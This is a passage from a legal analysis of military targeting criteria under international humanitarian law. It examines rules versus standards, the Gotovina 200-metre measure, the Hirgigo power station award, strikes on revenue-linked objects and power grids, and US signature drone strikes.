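The mistake would have been obvious to anyone who knew both that phone visits drove the score and that the ground floor was a phone shop. The engineer knew that phone visits drove the score. The analyst could have found out about the shop, but had no reason to think it mattered.

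Criteria written in ordinary words cause less of this trouble. A soldier ordered to attack command posts knows roughly what a command post is and why the enemy needs one, so he can notice that a shop doesn't fit. He can't compare a score of 84 with the building in front of him. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar difficulty, because their display showed them a label based on criteria that other people had set.

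Blanchard and Bruun discuss what lawyers call the "many hands problem", in which so many people, from designers to users, shape a system's behaviour through their decisions that it becomes hard to hold any of them to account. They developed the point for autonomous weapons but expect similar trouble with decision-support software, because forces can use it earlier and more widely. Relying on its output early in targeting may make it hard to reconstruct how a decision to use force was made. Counting the people involved would not reveal the loss of human judgement that Dorsey and Bo warn of, since in the phone-shop case a human acted at all six points.

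Some of the damage can be repaired. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that forces verify the software's outputs at the relevant stages of targeting and make specific people responsible for how much weight the outputs get. For the shop, that could mean showing the analyst which features produced the score of 84 and requiring some evidence that did not come from phones. It could also mean reporting each discovered mistake to the officer who set the threshold, so that she can change it. If she counts as someone who plans attacks, Article 57 obliges her to take such measures where feasible. If she does not, she has a vaguer duty of constant care, and could leave the threshold at 80 until someone ordered her to review it.

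## Fixed rules against case-by-case judgment

The staff officer who set the threshold at 80 replaced case-by-case judgement with a fixed number. Legal theorists call the number a rule and the judgement a standard. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule because the lawmaker decides what it requires before anyone drives. "Drive reasonably" is a standard because the driver has to work out what it requires on a particular road in particular weather, and a judge may later disagree. Cohen (2008), in *Rules and Standards in the Application of International Humanitarian Law*, says the difference depends on who decides and when, not on how complex the norm is.

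### When a rule pays for itself

The best-known economic account is *Rules Versus Standards* by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (1992), which compares the cost of working out the right answer in advance, under a rule, with the cost of working it out case by case, under a standard. A rule costs more to write because the lawmaker has to study the problem first. It costs less to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards. Rules are also easier to learn, so people are more likely to behave as the lawmaker intended. A rule is therefore cheaper when cases are many and alike, and a standard is cheaper when cases are rare or vary a lot.

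If lawyers and analysts need 200 hours to write a sound criterion and five minutes to apply it to each target, while judging a target from scratch takes an hour, the criterion saves time after about 220 targets. A large air campaign can pass that number on its first day. For 50 targets, the criterion takes about 204 hours and case-by-case judgment takes 50. For 1,000 targets, the criterion takes about 283 hours and case-by-case judgment takes 1,000.

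The calculation covers only staff time. Kaplow's comparison is meant for a lawmaker who considers the effects on everyone, including the harm done when a norm gives the wrong result. A force that writes its own targeting criteria saves staff time, but civilians suffer most of the harm from mistakes, so the force is likely to prefer rules more often than Kaplow's account justifies.

Kaplow also separates when a norm's content is decided from how detailed the norm is, a distinction he repeats in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule can be simple or have many exceptions. People who complain that rules are blunt are often comparing a simple rule with a carefully applied standard, and a more detailed rule would partly address their complaint.

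### How targeting law came to use standards

Most of the important terms in the law of targeting, such as "feasible", "excessive" and "definite military advantage", are standards rather than fixed rules. In *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards* debate, Townley (2017) describes the law as a mixture of the two. Even the ban on attacking civilian objects, which looks like a rule, depends on the definition of a military objective, which is partly a standard. Conversely, the US Joint Staff once described Article 57 as a "checklist", although the article uses the word "feasible", a typical standard.

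In 1956 the ICRC proposed banning attacks in towns that caused losses beyond the "immediate surroundings" of the objective, and some participants in the discussions suggested a limit of 300 metres. Sweden later proposed similar wording for Additional Protocol I. States chose the proportionality test instead, although several delegations objected that it was too vague. One delegate complained that the protection of civilians would depend on the subjective decisions of a single commander.

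The ban on area bombardment, by contrast, relies less on the attacker's judgment. Australia, Canada and others proposed forbidding an attacker to treat several objectives as one if it was "reasonably possible" to attack them separately. Other delegations replied that only the attacker could decide whether that was possible, so the wording would encourage area attacks. The final text instead refers to objectives that are "clearly separated and distinct", which an outsider can check on a map.

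Approving targeting criteria turns part of a standard back into a rule. The treaty requires someone to ask whether destroying a particular truck at a particular time offers a definite military advantage. A lawyer who approves "trucks carrying rockets" as a criterion answers that question in advance for all such trucks.

But a force cannot amend Article 57 by writing a criterion. Parliament can replace "drive reasonably" with a limit of 50, and a driver who keeps to 50 has then obeyed the speed law. A targeting criterion is more like a taxi company's rule that its drivers stay under 50, in a country where the law still requires them to drive reasonably. A driver who does 48 in thick fog breaks the law even though he has followed the company's rule.

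### One criterion and its mistakes

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases it should not, given its purpose, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases it should cover. Suppose the criterion in a war against group X is "truck carrying rockets". In one month, 100 trucks in the area are carrying rockets, and everyone identifies them correctly.

The criterion covers 100 trucks carrying rockets. Attacking 92 of them would be lawful. Government troops have captured three others and are driving the rockets away to blow them up, so destroying those trucks would offer no advantage. The remaining five are parked beside a crowded market, where the explosion would kill far more people than destroying the rockets could justify. The criterion leaves out 40 other vehicles that the force could lawfully attack, including vans full of rocket fuel and a farm cart with rockets under the hay.

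An observer who identified every object correctly would still make these eight mistakes if he treated the criterion as permission to fire. Better cameras therefore help only with classification errors, such as mistaking drainpipes for rockets.

Missing the 40 vehicles loses the force a military opportunity but breaches no duty to civilians, while the other eight mistakes could lead to unlawful deaths. Yet commanders notice the missed vehicles sooner, because rockets from them land on their own troops, and the natural response is to widen the criterion to "vehicles carrying rockets or related equipment". That covers the fuel vans, and also the mechanic who bought a generator that group X once used.

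The lawyer could add exceptions, such as "unless captured" or "unless near a market". This makes the rule more detailed, as Kaplow's distinction allows, but each exception helps only if the person applying it can see the relevant fact. A pilot can see a market but probably not who is driving. If the truck's load is covered, he can't see the rockets either, and in practice he may end up applying an unapproved criterion, "covered truck leaving a known depot at night".

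### Why some lawyers want firmer rules

People judge badly when they are frightened, tired or angry, and a rule written in calmer conditions leaves less to their judgement. The ICRC used this argument in 1956 to defend its plan to attach a list of recognised military objectives to the definition. It said that the attacking side should not be the only judge of what counted as one, because "in the tense atmosphere of war" it might justify any destruction. Yoram Dinstein, in a passage Townley quotes, wants a general definition with a non-exhaustive list of examples, to avoid vagueness while leaving room for new situations.

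Rules also make decisions more consistent. The committee on the NATO bombing accepted that commanders with different training and combat experience would not always agree about proportionality. If neighboring brigades treat the same kind of house differently, a family's safety depends on which brigade arrives. Wright (2012), writing in the ICRC's journal, has called for refining the proportionality standard further and for practical guidance on protecting civilians.

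Rules are also easier to audit. An inspector can check whether a truck carried rockets, but to judge whether civilian harm was "excessive", the inspector must reconstruct what the commander knew and how much he valued the target. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* notes that outsiders have limited access to the military information they would need to assess such decisions. Townley thinks this helps explain why the public increasingly wants objective rules. Campaigners and UN investigators now judge attacks within days, without the attacker's files. Townley warns that if governments do not respond, people may come to judge attacks by their effects alone. He suggests assessing some categories of attack in advance by their risk of being unlawful.

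Cohen questions whether standards protect people better. He argues that the law of war has moved from rules towards standards, partly because courts like the discretion that standards give them. He asks whether courts that had only a rule might have banned outright some measures that standards let them allow within limits.

The American law professor Geoffrey Corn takes a middle position. He sees precautions as concrete steps that staff can follow systematically, which favours rules of procedure. But Townley reports that Corn wants a sliding scale for how much information a commander needs, with more required as the target looks less like a uniformed enemy. This would suit criteria-level approval well, because a lawyer could approve "tanks of state Y" with light conditions and attach much heavier ones to "men who behave like members of group X".

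### What a fixed rule leaves out

Whoever writes a rule can plan only for the situations they foresee. The lawyer who approved strikes on trucks carrying rockets did not think of captured trucks because, in February, nobody had captured any. This is a serious problem in war because the enemy adapts to the rule. Once group X notices that trucks attract missiles, it can move its rockets in ambulances or force farmers to carry them.

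Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects software to push states towards fixed rules whatever lawyers prefer, because engineers have to turn legal terms into parameters. He thinks statistical certainty at preset levels of probability will probably replace the test of what a reasonable commander would decide. This may leave out parts of the law that depend on intent. For example, a civilian who shoots at an intruder to defend his family may not be taking a direct part in hostilities, because his act may have no connection with the war. Vestner expects algorithms either to disregard intent or to infer it from behaviour. He cites the opposing argument by Human Rights Watch and others that nobody can quantify the targeting rules, and that humans must therefore always make the decisions.

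The law leaves some room for fixed numbers. Israel's Supreme Court, in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, described proportionality as a zone within which several decisions may be lawful. A commander who adopts a fixed figure inside that zone for a common type of target has exercised his discretion once instead of many times. But the limits of the zone change with each case, so a figure that is lawful in one case may fall outside the zone in another.

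Rules also drift as people stretch their terms. After three trucks get away in a week, for example, people may start to read "carrying rockets" as "probably carrying rockets", and nobody goes back to the lawyer because the wording on the card is the same. Vestner thinks parameters written for software will influence the humans who work with it. If so, drift may spread from the software to decisions that people make themselves.

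People may also treat a limit as permission. Many drivers think a speed limit entitles them to drive at that speed, even in rain. Staff may likewise conclude that any number of expected civilian deaths below a preset threshold is acceptable, although the threshold is meant only to show when to ask a senior officer.

### Gotovina and the 200-metre measure

The clearest judicial lesson on fixed measures comes from an ICTY case, though the judges had made the measure themselves. Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general, commanded the southern part of Operation Storm, the August 1995 offensive that retook the Krajina region from Serb forces. His artillery shelled the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac. In 2011 the trial chamber convicted him and sentenced him to 24 years in prison, largely because it found that he had ordered unlawful attacks on those towns.

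The judges in Gotovina's trial at the ICTY had to work out from craters what the gunners had aimed at. They treated a shell that landed within 200 metres of a legitimate target as fired at that target, and any shell that landed further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. According to Gotovina's notice of appeal, only 5 per cent of more than 1,205 projectiles, or about 60, fell outside that limit.

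The witnesses had given quite different figures. The appeal judgment, which Voudouri excerpts in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, sets them out.

| Source | Margin of error | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Konings, prosecution expert | 18 to 60 m | Based on firing from 14.5 km, when the Croatian guns were 3.5 to 12.5 km further away |
| Rajčić, witness on the Croatian artillery | 70 to 75 m | Covered only 130 mm guns, and apparently ignored wind and temperature |
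| Leslie, prosecution witness | 400 m | Did not explicitly account for wind and temperature, so the trial chamber rejected it |
| Trial chamber | 200 m | No witness had suggested it |

The prosecution defended the margin as generous to Gotovina, since it was well above the figures given by two of the three witnesses. Gotovina replied that only 13 of the identified impacts would have fallen outside a 400-metre margin. So choosing a different round number could have removed more than three-quarters of the suspect shells.

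In November 2012 the appeals chamber unanimously held that the trial chamber had erred in deriving the 200-metre measure, because it had no evidence for that figure and did not explain how it had reached it. The trial chamber had rejected Leslie's estimate partly for ignoring wind and temperature, but did not try to show that its own figure accounted for them. It had also applied the same distance to every weapon, including rocket launchers that witnesses had called less precise than the guns.

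The prosecution argued that some shells had landed 700 or 800 metres from any identified target, too far for any reasonable margin. The majority answered that even these distant craters did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the shelling was unlawful, because there was no dependable margin and military vehicles might have been moving through Knin. It found that the rest of the case depended on the shelling being unlawful, and it acquitted Gotovina and his co-accused, Mladen Markač, over the dissents of Judges Agius and Pocar.

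Military lawyers had feared the trial judgment. A group of operational-law experts told the appeals chamber that military practice had never established a 200-metre limit, the SENSE Center reported. Gotovina's own ICTY appeal brief (2011) argued that the lawfulness of an attack depends on honest judgement under the conditions prevailing at the time. The appeals chamber rejected the 200-metre limit without going that far, and its reasoning leaves room for a margin of error based on evidence about the actual guns, ranges and weather.

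The 200-metre measure produced errors in both directions. It counted as suspect any shell that a gunner had fired at a moving army lorry, or that the wind had carried 250 metres off target. It also excused a shell that a gunner had aimed at a family's house, if the house stood 150 metres from a barracks. The chamber considered other evidence, but Gotovina argued that it had interpreted that evidence in light of the measure. For example, he said the number of shells that landed beyond 200 metres had led the chamber to discount Rajčić's testimony that his orders were lawful. If he was right, the other evidence could not serve as an independent check on the measure.

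A court and a targeting staff should treat such a number differently. In a criminal trial, doubt about the margin favours the accused, so too small a figure is unfair to the general. In planning, too small a figure endangers civilians, because staff who believe that shells land within 200 metres will think a street 300 metres away is safe. An untested threshold in a targeting system would be at least as objectionable as the trial chamber's measure, and there may be no chance to appeal against it.

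### When the user must depart from the rule

A criterion is a lawful rule of thumb if the people applying it may depart from it, and must do so, when the facts show that it gives the wrong result. Otherwise it has replaced the judgement that Article 57 requires. The force's orders have to permit the people applying the criterion to depart from it, but the law already obliges them to, because the legal standard still binds the force after a lawyer has approved the criterion. A crew that sees the rocket truck beside the market has to hold fire even though the truck meets the criterion.

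The duty applies in one direction only. Anyone applying the criterion can decline to attack something it covers, but a crew that sees rocket fuel in a van may not add vans to the list itself. It has to ask for approval or find another order that covers the van. This answers much of the worry that discretion will destroy the benefits of a rule, because the rule still sets an outer limit on what crews may attack, and inspectors can still check it. If crews also record why they held fire, the lawyer learns where the criterion covers too much.

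Allowing departures from the rule uses up some of the time it saved. If checking for signs that the rule gives the wrong result adds ten minutes to each of the 1,000 targets in the earlier example, the total rises from 283 hours to 450, still less than half the time needed to judge each target from scratch.

Written permission to depart from a criterion is not enough. The crew also needs to know the criterion's purpose to recognise when following it would be a mistake, and an officer who reprimands crews for letting trucks go will soon teach them not to look for such mistakes. The analyst who saw a score of 84 was free to reject the phone-repair shop, but he couldn't tell from the number why he should. Software that applies the criterion and fires without anyone watching can depart from it only where an engineer has written an exception in advance. That exception is another rule, and it covers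 only the mistakes the engineer foresaw.

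## Declaring whole categories of objects to be military objectives

Whole categories of objects are hard to approve because an object can be a military objective one week and a civilian object the next. Under Article 52(2), an object must make an effective contribution to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) applies both requirements to civilian infrastructure.

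Suppose on Monday a column of enemy tanks is about to cross a road bridge on its way to the front. The bridge's use contributes to military action, and destroying it would stop the tanks. By Friday the tanks have crossed, the front has moved 200 kilometres and only buses use the bridge. It is now a civilian object, unless the attacker has good reason to think the enemy army will cross it again.

A lawyer who approves "bridges on supply routes" as a category in February can say that such bridges are capable of contributing to military action, but nobody can know that far ahead what destroying a particular bridge will achieve in October.

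### Lists that governments tried and dropped

States first tried to list the things that forces could attack. Hague Convention IX of 1907, on naval bombardment, banned shelling undefended ports and towns but let a commander destroy their military works, naval establishments, arms depots, warships in the harbour, and workshops or plant that the enemy's fleet or army could use. The last category is very broad, because an army could use almost any workshop.

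The air warfare rules that jurists drafted at The Hague in 1923 defined a military objective as something whose destruction would give the attacker a distinct military advantage, but they allowed aircraft to bomb only military forces, military works and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and transport lines that the enemy used for military purposes. States never adopted these rules, and Crimes of War, a reference work on the laws of war, attributes the bombing of cities in the Second World War partly to the lack of any meaningful definition of a military objective.

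The ICRC's draft rules of 1956 put the list of categories in an annex and added a safeguard. To count as a military objective, an object had to belong to a listed category, and destroying it had to offer a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The annex included barracks, airfields and arms stores, which hardly anyone would dispute, along with transport lines and industries of fundamental importance to the war. Power plants were included only if they produced mainly for military consumption. Governments showed little interest, and the draft never became a treaty.

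The negotiators of Additional Protocol I kept the wording of the safeguard and dropped the list. Any list would have covered an arms factory that had closed and left out a school that troops had turned into a firing position. States with very different armies and industries would also have had to agree on every entry and reopen the treaty when weapons changed.

Benvenisti's *The Birth and Life of the Definition of Military Objectives* gives a more political account. It attributes the definition to a West German law professor who had belonged to the Nazi party, and to a Western effort to favour regular armies over guerrillas and expose the guerrillas' civilian supporters to harm. Benvenisti says the Non-Aligned states then turned the treaty against regular armies. If he is right, the definition was open-ended partly because that suited the armies that would apply it.

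The wording is nevertheless widely accepted. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing treated it as the generally accepted definition. Armed forces still make lists for their own use, such as the US codes for types of facility and NATO's approved sets of targets, but listing something does not make it a lawful target.

### When a category is safe to clear

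Tanks and missile launchers are military by nature. An attacker who recognises a tank therefore knows that it meets the first part of the test, and nearly always the second, because destroying a tank weakens the enemy almost anywhere. Exceptions such as wrecks and museum pieces are rare. The US Law of War Manual goes further and categorically classifies military equipment and bases, other than medical and religious ones, as military objectives.

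Most other objects qualify only through their location, purpose or use, and a lawyer can settle much less about them in advance.

| Object | Usual ground | What a lawyer can settle in advance | What someone must still establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, missile launcher | Nature | Nearly everything | That it is a working one in enemy hands |
| Bridge | Use, purpose or location | That bridges can matter to an army's movements | Whether the enemy needs this bridge now or plans to use it |
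| Power station | Use or purpose | That some stations support military action | What this one supplies, and what its loss would do to enemy forces |
| House | Use | That a house in use as a command post qualifies | Whether group X uses this house today |
| Lorry | Use | That a lorry carrying weapons qualifies | What is in the back |

Approving a whole category of objects is fairly safe when the feature that defines the category also makes each object in it a military objective. Tanks meet this test, and so do houses that group X is using as command posts, although analysts still have a lot of work to do to identify those houses. Power stations do not meet it, because generating electricity does not by itself make a building a military objective. The electricity must also help the enemy's forces, and cutting it off must bring a military advantage.

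### The power station at Hirgigo

A tribunal that Eritrea and Ethiopia set up after their war of 1998 to 2000 had to decide how much the category covers. On 28 May 2000, two Ethiopian jets dropped seven bombs on the Hirgigo power station, about ten kilometres from the Eritrean port of Massawa, and damaged it badly. Construction was finished, but engineers were still testing the station, which had supplied power only briefly. Ethiopia said its pilots had been aiming at anti-aircraft missile launchers there. The tribunal rejected this, partly because all seven bombs had fallen on the plant itself.

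In its 2005 *Partial Award*, a majority of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held that the station was a military objective. The majority reasoned from power stations in general, which it said "usually" qualify because they are so important to a state's wartime communications, transport and industry. It excepted stations that an attacker knows, or should know, are separate from the general grid and supply only hospitals or other uses that cannot affect the state's ability to wage war.

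Eritrea had offered evidence that this particular station was not yet producing power for the country, that the army had its own generators, and that the defence ministry used no more than 4 per cent of the non-military supply. Under the ICRC's 1956 annex, that figure would probably have decided the case in Eritrea's favour.

The majority reasoned from Massawa and did not address the figure directly. The port and naval base were military objectives, so the plant that powered them contributed to military action. So did Hirgigo, which was going to replace that plant, because an object's "purpose" includes its intended future use. The main evidence for the replacement was a remark by an Eritrean electricity official that the old plant was "on its last legs". On the second part of the test, the majority thought destroying a large plant meant for an area with a port and naval base would in general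 offer an advantage. It added that the economic loss put pressure on Eritrea to end the war. Andemariam, Tesfalidet and Affa (2025) point out that the decision on the power station takes up six pages of a 57-page award.

The Commission's president, Hans van Houtte, dissented. He wrote that an object's contribution to military action must be effective in the actual situation, since otherwise anything of potential use to enemy troops could become a target. He put the burden of proof on the attacker and found that Ethiopia had offered only a general statement about cutting off Massawa's power. Ethiopia had never bombed the port, or the old plant that was actually supplying it. He also rejected the argument from economic pressure, because a civilian object does not become a military objective just because its loss might bring leaders to the negotiating table.

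Van Houtte's strongest argument was that Ethiopia could not have weighed the advantage of bombing the station against the civilian damage beforehand, because by its own account it had not planned to bomb it. International law, he wrote, "does not permit bombing first and justification later". An accurate general statement about power stations, made at a hearing five years later, cannot replace a judgement that nobody made at the time.

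The majority treated a power station as a target unless something sets it apart, while van Houtte relied on the presumption that, in case of doubt, a normally civilian object is civilian. His view is closer to the treaty. The majority's argument about economic pressure is also circular, because it holds that economic loss is a lawful way to gain an advantage when the attack is on a military objective, and the question was whether Hirgigo was one. In the majority's favour, grids supply both military and civilian users, and an attacker can seldom trace where a particular station's power goes. But that is a reason to study the grid first, which planners of a deliberate strike usually have time to do.

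The US Law of War Manual repeats the sentence about power stations almost word for word as general guidance, so an inference that divided the Commission now helps lawyers to approve a whole category of objects as targets.

### Oil trucks, drug laboratories and bank branches

Hirgigo was going to supply a naval base, but the United States claims that an object can also contribute to military action by earning money for the enemy. In its manual, it interprets the definition to include "war-supporting" and "war-sustaining" objects, words that the treaty does not contain. An ammunition factory is war-supporting, while oil or cotton that a party sells abroad is war-sustaining. American lawyers often cite the Union's destruction of Confederate cotton in the Civil War as a precedent.

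In late 2015 US aircraft began a campaign against the oil trade of Islamic State (IS), the jihadist group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria. On 16 November they destroyed 116 tanker trucks near Albu Kamal in eastern Syria. About 45 minutes before the strike, they dropped leaflets telling the drivers to run, because US officials thought the drivers were probably civilians.

Two arguments could justify those strikes. One applies to tankers taking fuel to IS vehicles, which contribute to military action by their use, and few lawyers would object to attacking them. The other applies to tankers taking crude to market, which contribute only money. Many drivers were independent traders who bought oil at the wells, so IS already had their money before the strikes, and the advantage came from deterring future buyers. An approval to strike "IS oil trucks" covers both kinds, which look alike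 from the air.

In Afghanistan the United States applied the theory to buildings with people inside. UNAMA's *Airstrikes on Alleged Drug-Processing Facilities* (2019), a report by the UN mission in Afghanistan with the UN human rights office, traces the practice to 2008, when NATO authorised its force to act against drug facilities that supported the insurgency. In January 2009 Der Spiegel reported guidance from General John Craddock, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, that it was "no longer necessary to produce intelligence or other evidence" that each trafficker or facility was a military objective. Hardly any other published text so openly replaces approval of individual targets with approval of a category. Some allies objected that the guidance would break international law, and NATO said that the campaign would follow the law.

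US forces launched a new campaign against drug laboratories in November 2017, mostly hitting empty buildings at night. On 5 May 2019 they struck more than 60 sites in the western provinces of Farah and Nimroz around midday, with people inside. The UN investigated the strikes for four months, and US forces answered its investigators in writing.

| Question | UNAMA's findings | US reply |
|---|---|---|
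| Who ran the laboratories? | Criminal groups, which paid taxes to the Taliban | The Taliban, exclusively |
| Were they military objectives? | No, because money is too indirect a contribution | Yes, because they directly funded the fighting |
| Were the workers lawful targets? | No, because making drugs is not direct participation in hostilities | Yes, as Taliban members, with or without a combat role |
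| Which sites did the bombs hit? | Laboratories, and also homes, shops and a fuel station | Laboratories, sparing some where civilians were at risk |
| How many civilians were killed or injured? | 39 verified, 30 of them dead, and credible reports of 37 more | None, though US forces later called civilian harm "conceivable" |

Of the 30 verified dead, 17 were laboratory workers. They would have been lawful targets if the US legal theory were correct and they really were Taliban members. The other 13 would still have died because somebody misidentified a building or accepted the risk to people nearby. If UNAMA is right about the law, the US was wrong to classify the laboratories as military objectives, and even perfect intelligence would not have made any of them a lawful target. The US also treated the type of building as evidence about the people in it, although it says that separate intelligence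 confirmed they were Taliban members.

Revenue is a poor criterion for military objectives because so many things produce it. The Taliban taxed other businesses in the areas it controlled, so the same reasoning would also cover farms and shops. UNAMA cites the researchers David Mansfield and Alex Soderholm, who found that Afghan government authorities charged 100 to 150 dollars for each truck taking plant material to the laboratories, so by this criterion one truck could sustain both sides. The US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction doubted that the military could measure what the strikes cost the Taliban, and without a measurement it is hard to call the advantage "definite".

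Article 52(2) requires an object to contribute to "military action", and if revenue were enough, a state's whole tax base would meet the test. Defenders of the US view can reply that money buys rockets, and that burning a fighter's wages is more humane than killing him. That may be true, but whether an attack is more humane than the alternative is not part of the test. The same difficulty over revenue arises with the boats said to carry drugs that US forces have attacked since 2025.

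Israel used a similar argument in Lebanon. On the night of 20 October 2024 it bombed branches of Al-Qard Al-Hassan, a financial association linked to the armed group and political party Hezbollah, after warning people to move away. It makes small interest-free loans, often against gold, and had about 30 branches. The Israeli military said the association paid for Hezbollah's weapons and operatives, and that one target was an underground vault holding tens of millions of dollars in cash and gold. Amnesty International called for a war-crimes investigation. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, said the law does not allow attacks on an enemy's financial infrastructure, even if it indirectly sustains the fighting.

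The vault is Israel's best example because it held something specific. A strike on a branch that mostly kept local families' gold is much harder to justify, even under the US theory, since its loss would harm the borrowers more than Hezbollah. A targeting officer can't tell from the institution's name which kind of branch a building is.

### Power grids in Ukraine and Iran

In 2024 judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) examined a whole campaign of missile attacks on Ukrainian power plants and substations, from October 2022 until at least March 2023. In March they issued arrest warrants over these attacks for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June they added Sergei Shoigu, a former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. Russia says it strikes energy sites that serve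 Ukraine's armed forces and arms industry.

The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were aimed at civilian objects, though they did not say that power stations are always civilian. For any installations that may have been military objectives, they found that the expected civilian harm would have been clearly excessive. Correctly classifying power stations as military objectives would therefore not have been enough to make the strikes lawful, because proportionality still depended on the harm to people who would lose heat and water in winter.

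The court made these findings at the warrant stage, where the standard of proof is low. The warrants do not expire, but Russia is not a member of the court, rejects its jurisdiction and does not hand over its officials, so there has been no trial to test the evidence.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, President Trump threatened to "obliterate" every Iranian power plant unless Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours, according to SAN's *War crime or strategy?*. He then postponed the strikes for talks. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, defended the threat by saying that the Revolutionary Guard controls much of Iran's infrastructure and uses it to power the war effort. The claim about use fits the legal test, but control alone does not, because ownership is not one of the four grounds in Article 52(2).

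The claim that every power plant is a military objective is especially hard to defend in Iran's case. Solomon, in *Trump delays energy strikes, but Iran's infrastructure is already battered*, cites the economist Esfandyar Batmanghelidj, who counts nearly 500 power plants, the largest with only 4 per cent of national capacity. The average plant has about 0.2 per cent. Destroying one would rarely hurt Iran's forces unless it supplied a base or an arms factory, while destroying all of them would hurt the forces but also cut off power to some 90 million people.

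Trump renewed the threat in July after a ceasefire collapsed. Naharnet's *Trump threatens to hit Iran power plants next week if no deal* (2026) quotes him saying that the United States would knock out all the plants and bridges "unless they get to the table and negotiate". The Hirgigo majority accepted this kind of bargaining advantage, over van Houtte's objection, but only for a station that it had already tied to a naval base.

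The strikes that followed were much smaller than the threat. On 17 July Iran acknowledged attacks on its power infrastructure for the first time (The New Indian Express, *Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people to use less electricity*, 2026). Chouiref (2026), in *US strikes hit southern Iran, power station near Bushehr nuclear plant*, quotes the governor of Bushehr as saying that a missile hit a power station and left a village without electricity for about two hours. Around the start of September, Iranian officials said that US strikes had hit several points on the grid in Hormozgan province, according to Elbalad's *التليفزيون الإيراني*. US Central Command described its targets as military and said that it was reducing Iran's ability to threaten shipping. A substation that fed a coastal radar could fit that description. Checking the claim would require knowing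 what each site supplied, and a category such as "power infrastructure" does not include that information.

Iran has attacked and threatened infrastructure too. In July it struck a power and water plant in Kuwait (Pandey, 2026, *US Bombs Iranian Infrastructure; Tehran Hits Kuwait Power Plant In Retaliation*). By mid-November its parliament speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, had announced a "new rule" that any dam, port or power station near a US or Israeli base counts as a dual-use object, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Иран готов атаковать гражданские объекты возле баз США и Израиля*. He was answering analysts who, he said, had recommended precise strikes on dams near Iranian missile sites.

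Ghalibaf's rule depends only on distance, which is easy to measure but is weak evidence of military use. A dam five kilometres from an air base contributes to military action if the base depends on its electricity, but it is a civilian object if the base has its own generators. Article 56 of the Protocol forbids most attacks even on dams that are military objectives if the released water could cause severe civilian losses.

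## Signature strikes in Pakistan and Yemen

Ghalibaf's rule relies on an outward sign, and the Americans who ran drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen often had to rely on outward signs to judge people. They could watch a man for days without learning his name, and had to infer from his behaviour whether he was a fighter.

The 2011 strike in Yemen that killed the American-born preacher Anwar al-Awlaki was a personality strike, an attack on a known individual. A signature strike targets unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern. Before a personality strike, a lawyer can read a file about the target. Nobody can compile such a file on an unidentified person, so a lawyer can review only the pattern unless one is on duty when the drone finds the target.

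### From names to patterns

The CIA carried out its first drone strike in Pakistan in 2004, but in the early years its strikes killed few people on its list of "high-value targets". The journalist Mark Mazzetti, quoted by the blog emptywheel, writes that other strikes fell through because Pakistan was slow to approve them or because the targets seemed to have been warned. In July 2008 the agency's director, Michael Hayden, took the White House a plan to act without Pakistan, and President George W. Bush accepted it. According to the reporter David Sanger, as cited by Inter Press Service, Bush also dropped the requirements for accurate intelligence on a specific high-value target and for assurances against civilian casualties.

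The CIA could now attack people without knowing their names. Reuters' *The drone affair* (2010) cites US officials as saying that a secret directive, which Bush issued and Obama continued, had broadly expanded the "target set".

Public accounts do not identify who approved each signature, but they give some idea of who approved the strikes. The New York Times reported in May 2012 that Obama signed off on every strike in Yemen and Somalia, but only on the riskier strikes in Pakistan, about a third of the total there. That left the CIA to approve most strikes in Pakistan. PBS's *Inside the CIA's Kill List* describes a looser arrangement for Yemen, in which the president had to approve operations in the country and regional commanders then had authority over strikes. The two accounts may describe different years.

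In Yemen the CIA worked alongside the military's Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which ran its own drone programme. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* summarises a leaked study of how the US government authorised strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Seven decision-makers, including the president, had to agree, and a single objection stopped the strike. Two independent kinds of intelligence had to confirm that the person belonged to an approved terrorist organisation, and there could be no contradictory intelligence.

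In April 2012 the Washington Post reported that the White House had allowed the CIA and JSOC to strike in Yemen without knowing who would die, if intercepts, informants and aerial surveillance pointed to an important operative or a plot against US interests. Officials described this policy as narrower than the one in Pakistan, where the targets included ordinary fighters on their way to Afghanistan, and it did cover a narrower class of people. Whether it was also more accurate would depend on the evidence behind each strike, and evidence that reliably shows a man is important without showing who he is must be rare.

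### The counts and their limits

The most quoted figure on these strikes comes from data that US officials gave Reuters in 2010. The CIA counted some 500 people killed in Pakistan between 2008 and 2010 as militants, and only about 8 per cent of them, or roughly 40, were mid-level or senior. Kevin Jon Heller, in the abstract included in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, treats that 8 per cent as the people whose identities the CIA could have known in advance.

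The figure makes it likely that many of the dead were unknown to the people who killed them, but it does not show what share of the strikes were signature strikes. A strike on a named commander can also kill his driver and guards, who would count among the low-level dead, and the CIA may have known some low-ranking men by name.

The CIA also decided who counted as a militant. The Express Tribune's *Drone strikes killed 500 militants* (2010) reports an American estimate of 500 militants and fewer than 30 civilians killed. Reuters counted nearly 850 people killed in at least 110 strikes, about 300 more than the American estimate accounts for. A Pakistani intelligence officer told Reuters that one in five of the dead were non-combatants. Pakistan's government has given three different figures for civilian deaths, 400, 147 and 67, according to Common Dreams' *6 Months After Obama Promised to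 Divulge More on Drones* (2013).

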